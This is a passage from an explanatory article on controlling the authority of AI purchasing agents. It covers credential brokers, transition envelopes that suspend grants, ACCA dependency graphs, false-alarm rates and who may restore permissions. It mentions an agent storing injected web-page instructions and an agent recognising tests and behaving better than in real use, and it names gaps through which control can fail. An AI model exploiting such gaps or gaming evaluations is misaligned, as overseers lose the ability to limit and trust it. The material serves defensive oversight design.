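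Under one proposal, a broker, a program outside the agent's control, quarantines each new resource. The broker finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do, then decides whether the agent may use it. It considers every power the agent already has, because two powers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For instance, a policy might allow an agent to read confidential files or to publish on the web, but not both. The agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, rather than the password or key itself, and the broker checks the permission again at each use.

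In tests with five kinds of resource, the model accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both permitted cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. Zhu and Wang chose these cases in advance to exercise their rules, so the perfect scores are better evidence that the implementation follows those rules than that it would stop new attacks. The broker must also be able to interpret each provider's permissions, and the quarantine fails if a provider gives a credential directly to the agent.

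For Alice, the broker would hold the trade account's login and either withhold it or let G use it for orders within her limits. The broker should also list the account among G's carriers. Otherwise, G could keep using the credit after S cancelled the token that paid for it.

### Agents that change by learning

The agent may change after Alice approves it. It may store new instructions in memory, acquire skills or switch to another model, while its key and token stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that every grant of authority specify two limits. The ceiling bounds what the agent may do, and the transition envelope lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant valid.

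Suppose G reads on a web page that buyers should always choose express delivery and stores this as a rule. All its orders are still under $2,000, so it has not exceeded the ceiling. But if the envelope excludes storing instructions from untrusted pages, the monitor suspends the grant before G's next order. Below the ceiling, G's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only when specified evidence supports the increase.

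Zhang and Zhang prove that changes in the agent cannot take its effects above the ceiling, through this chain:

```
actual effects  ⊆  requested effects  ⊆  active authority  ⊆  ceiling
```

The monitor enforces the second and third steps. The first step is an assumption, which can fail if an updated tool does more than its request indicates. The proof also requires that every protected action pass through the monitor and that the agent have no control over the monitor.

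They identify six kinds of change to watch for: changes in the agent's control software and memory, its tools, its sub-agents, the stage of the task, the sources it trusts, and the enforcement itself. Monitoring only the software would miss a change of stage. For example, a programming agent needs more authority when it moves from testing code to publishing it, even though the agent itself is unchanged. Cancelling the grant after every change to the agent's files would be too strict, since most such changes are harmless.

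Shajari acknowledges this work as the closest to ACCA, which borrows the idea of a fixed ceiling. ACCA has no list of changes that end a grant. If G's software moves from version 17 to version 18, the test results for version 17 remain valid but may no longer apply, and G loses only the authority that depended on them. This is less severe than suspension, and G could still compare prices, for example. But it works only if somebody has recorded what the tests depended on, whereas a monitor could suspend the grant whenever it detects a change that isn't in the envelope.

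Zhang and Zhang's preprint contains no measurements. Shajari's tests replaced one model with another but did not include an agent that learned while working. Neither provides evidence about how often ordinary learning would interrupt an agent unnecessarily.

### False alarms, missing links and delay

Harmful orders are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 orders a month, of which 10 are unauthorised. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 orders, so around 92% of its alarms are false. If each alarm narrowed an agent's authority, customers would soon ask M to turn the monitor off.

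An attacker can exploit this by sending false complaints until G is useless, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. Having only one epoch per agent makes the damage worse, because a change to any part of G's authority cancels every approval still waiting, including one for a $50 box of pens. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration for uncertain reports and giving each task its own epoch, but has tested neither.

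The dependency graph can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. If nobody has recorded that G's limit depends on the token-writing software, replacing that software leaves the graph and the epoch unchanged, so M keeps accepting orders. In the test where somebody changed the dashboard's colours, the prototype correctly ignored a change with no recorded link to authority, but it would also have ignored a dangerous change whose link nobody had recorded. Shajari says that the tests do not establish that the graph is complete, and that declaring dependencies may take at least as much work as listing the events that should cancel permissions.

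A new fact takes time to reach the enforcement point because a monitor has to notice the change, the system has to recalculate G's authority, and M has to receive the result. Recalculation takes only 3.6 microseconds, but Alice's complaint might sit in an inbox for two days. Until M receives the result, the old limits determine how much Alice can lose. If G has $3,000 left of its weekly allowance, it can spend at most $3,000 more that week, however late the warning arrives. A low fixed limit therefore limits Alice's losses even when the evidence system fails.

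Short-lived tokens are a simpler alternative. S could issue tokens that last five minutes and stop renewing them when the evidence no longer justifies the permission. M would need no graph or epochs. However, G would have to contact S constantly, and an order might still wait in a queue after its token expired. Shajari recognises that a fair test would compare ACCA with well-built systems of this kind, but has not yet done one. Until somebody does, M's owners have little reason to choose ACCA, the more complex method, for an agent that buys stationery, because its permissions depend on only a few facts.

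### Who may restore authority

When G loses authority because evidence no longer applies, new evidence can restore it. In Shajari's market test, the agent's limit returned automatically once the market was back within the evaluated conditions. For Alice's token, S could compare another 1,000 tokens with their screens, and M's policy could then raise G's limit back to $2,000 without new approval from Alice, who had already approved that ceiling.

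G should have no part in judging that evidence. Shajari would let an agent request more authority but not decide whether the evidence justifies it. Zhang and Zhang add that a record of successful tasks may be useful for choosing how much of the permitted authority to activate. But if G can produce the evidence itself, they argue, the only secure limit is the ceiling. A tighter limit needs something outside G's control, such as an independent evaluator or a new signature from a person. Shajari notes that even an independent test can mislead if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use.

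Restoring authority more slowly than the system removes it would also be sensible, because a mistaken reduction delays some orders, while a mistaken increase may let G place orders that M cannot take back. Shajari suggests waiting periods to prevent authority from switching back and forth, provided they never delay a necessary reduction.

No evidence about G's reliability can restore consent that Alice has withdrawn. In Zhu and Wang's revocation model, a retired permission never becomes active again, and advancing the epoch does not create a replacement. Alice would have to give a new permission, and S would have to show her the new limits before signing it.
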